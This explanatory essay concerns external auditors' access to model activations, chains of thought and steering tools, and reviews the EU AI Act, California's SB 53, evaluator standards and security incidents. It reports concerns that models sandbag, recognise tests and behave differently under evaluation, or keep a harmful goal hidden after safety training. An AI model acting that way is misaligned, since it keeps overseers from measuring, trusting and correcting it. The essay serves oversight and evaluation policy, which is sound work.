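Redaction is a particular problem for evidence from activations. If an auditor reports that a probe flagged 2% of conversations, readers need to know how the auditor trained the probe, which layer it read and how often it raised false alarms. A developer might redact the layer and the training prompts as confidential. Without them, an outside expert couldn't tell whether the probe had detected deception or role-play.

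### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using state-of-the-art methods. Its Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply, has the most specific wording on access. According to Apollo Research's summary of Appendix 3.4, adequate access for in-house evaluators includes chains of thought and, as appropriate, activations, gradients and logits (the scores for each possible token). Access to these does not include permission to steer the model.

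Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to use independent external evaluators unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed, or the company has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. The words "as appropriate" could let a company decide that outsiders don't need access to activations. Apollo Research therefore wants official guidelines to define what counts as state-of-the-art access.

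California's SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report how much they involved outside evaluators. The law doesn't give evaluators a right to any particular kind of access, so a company could comply by reporting that it involved them very little.

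According to Anthropic, companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible but thinks the pilots fall well short of Altman's own promise. A company could keep a pledge to work with auditors while giving them only prompts and outputs.

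Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1, which covers the minimum conditions under which they should work. The AI Evaluator Forum publishes it, and Transluce will use it to document the conditions of its pilot. This should make audits easier to compare, but a standard that evaluators adopt can't require developers to release activations.

### The case for activations by default

Apollo Research and AVERI, an institute that studies the auditing of leading AI models, want evaluators to routinely get more access, at a minimum to raw chains of thought, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and activations. They argue that evaluators should get activations by default whenever there are reasonable grounds to suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, even if the model rarely mentions tests. Safety training may stop a model from expressing a harmful goal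 without removing the goal, and they expect activations to be harder to disguise through training than outputs.

They also argue that evaluators should assume that evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects black-box results. That goes further than the evidence, since Anthropic's steering experiments mostly found modest effects. But the case for access doesn't depend on that assumption, because an auditor needs to read and change a particular model's activations to find out whether evaluation awareness matters for it.

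For this reason, Apollo Research and AVERI want developers to share their steering tools. If a company suppresses test recognition in its own safety tests, outside evaluators should be able to do the same through a "steerable endpoint", an interface to a model with steering built in. The auditor could run the file-deletion test with suppression on and off, and the developer wouldn't have to reveal the direction or the weights.

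To interpret the results, though, an auditor with an on-off switch would also need control directions, a range of strengths, and readings that show whether recognition fell.

The third proposal is parity, which means giving outside evaluators access equivalent to what the developer used in its own evaluations. A developer could refuse if it showed that the access was unnecessary or that an alternative worked as well. Parity is attractive because the company has already built the tools and can't easily claim they are useless. But it requires little of a company that never looks inside its models, and might discourage one from starting, so the minimum list of access is needed to cover such companies.

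Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests organising evaluations around claims that evaluators try to verify or falsify. This would also help decide what access to grant. If OpenAI claimed only that a probe separates tests from ordinary work, recordings of activations would be enough to check it. If it claimed that recognising tests doesn't affect a model's behaviour, the evaluator could ask to steer the model and explain why recordings aren't enough.

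### Security and capacity

Developers have good reasons to restrict some of what auditors can see and publish. Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes OpenAI's principles for outside assessments, which propose "grey box" access for testing safeguards and time for developers to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Delaying publication is reasonable when a finding reveals a working method of getting around safeguards, but there is less reason to delay a finding that can't help an attacker.

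Evaluators can be targets too. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it treated both as near-misses and spent more on security. A successful attack could have been far more serious if METR had stored a company's weights or unlimited recordings, which is a reason for METR to run its experiments on the company's own machines.

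Limited capacity may be a harder problem to solve, because on-site teams are small and each experiment needs computing power as well as permission. The UK AI Security Institute found that raising the budget for a simulated hacking exercise from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. An auditor with full access but a small budget could therefore badly underestimate what a model can do. Steering experiments multiply the computing power needed. Testing 200 scenarios at five strengths, with one test-related direction and 19 controls, would take 20,000 runs.

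EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An embedded team might steer a model correctly but misread the result, and nobody outside the company could rerun the experiment. A developer could reduce that risk by keeping the audited version available to a second team and giving them the same prompts, steering directions and steering strengths.
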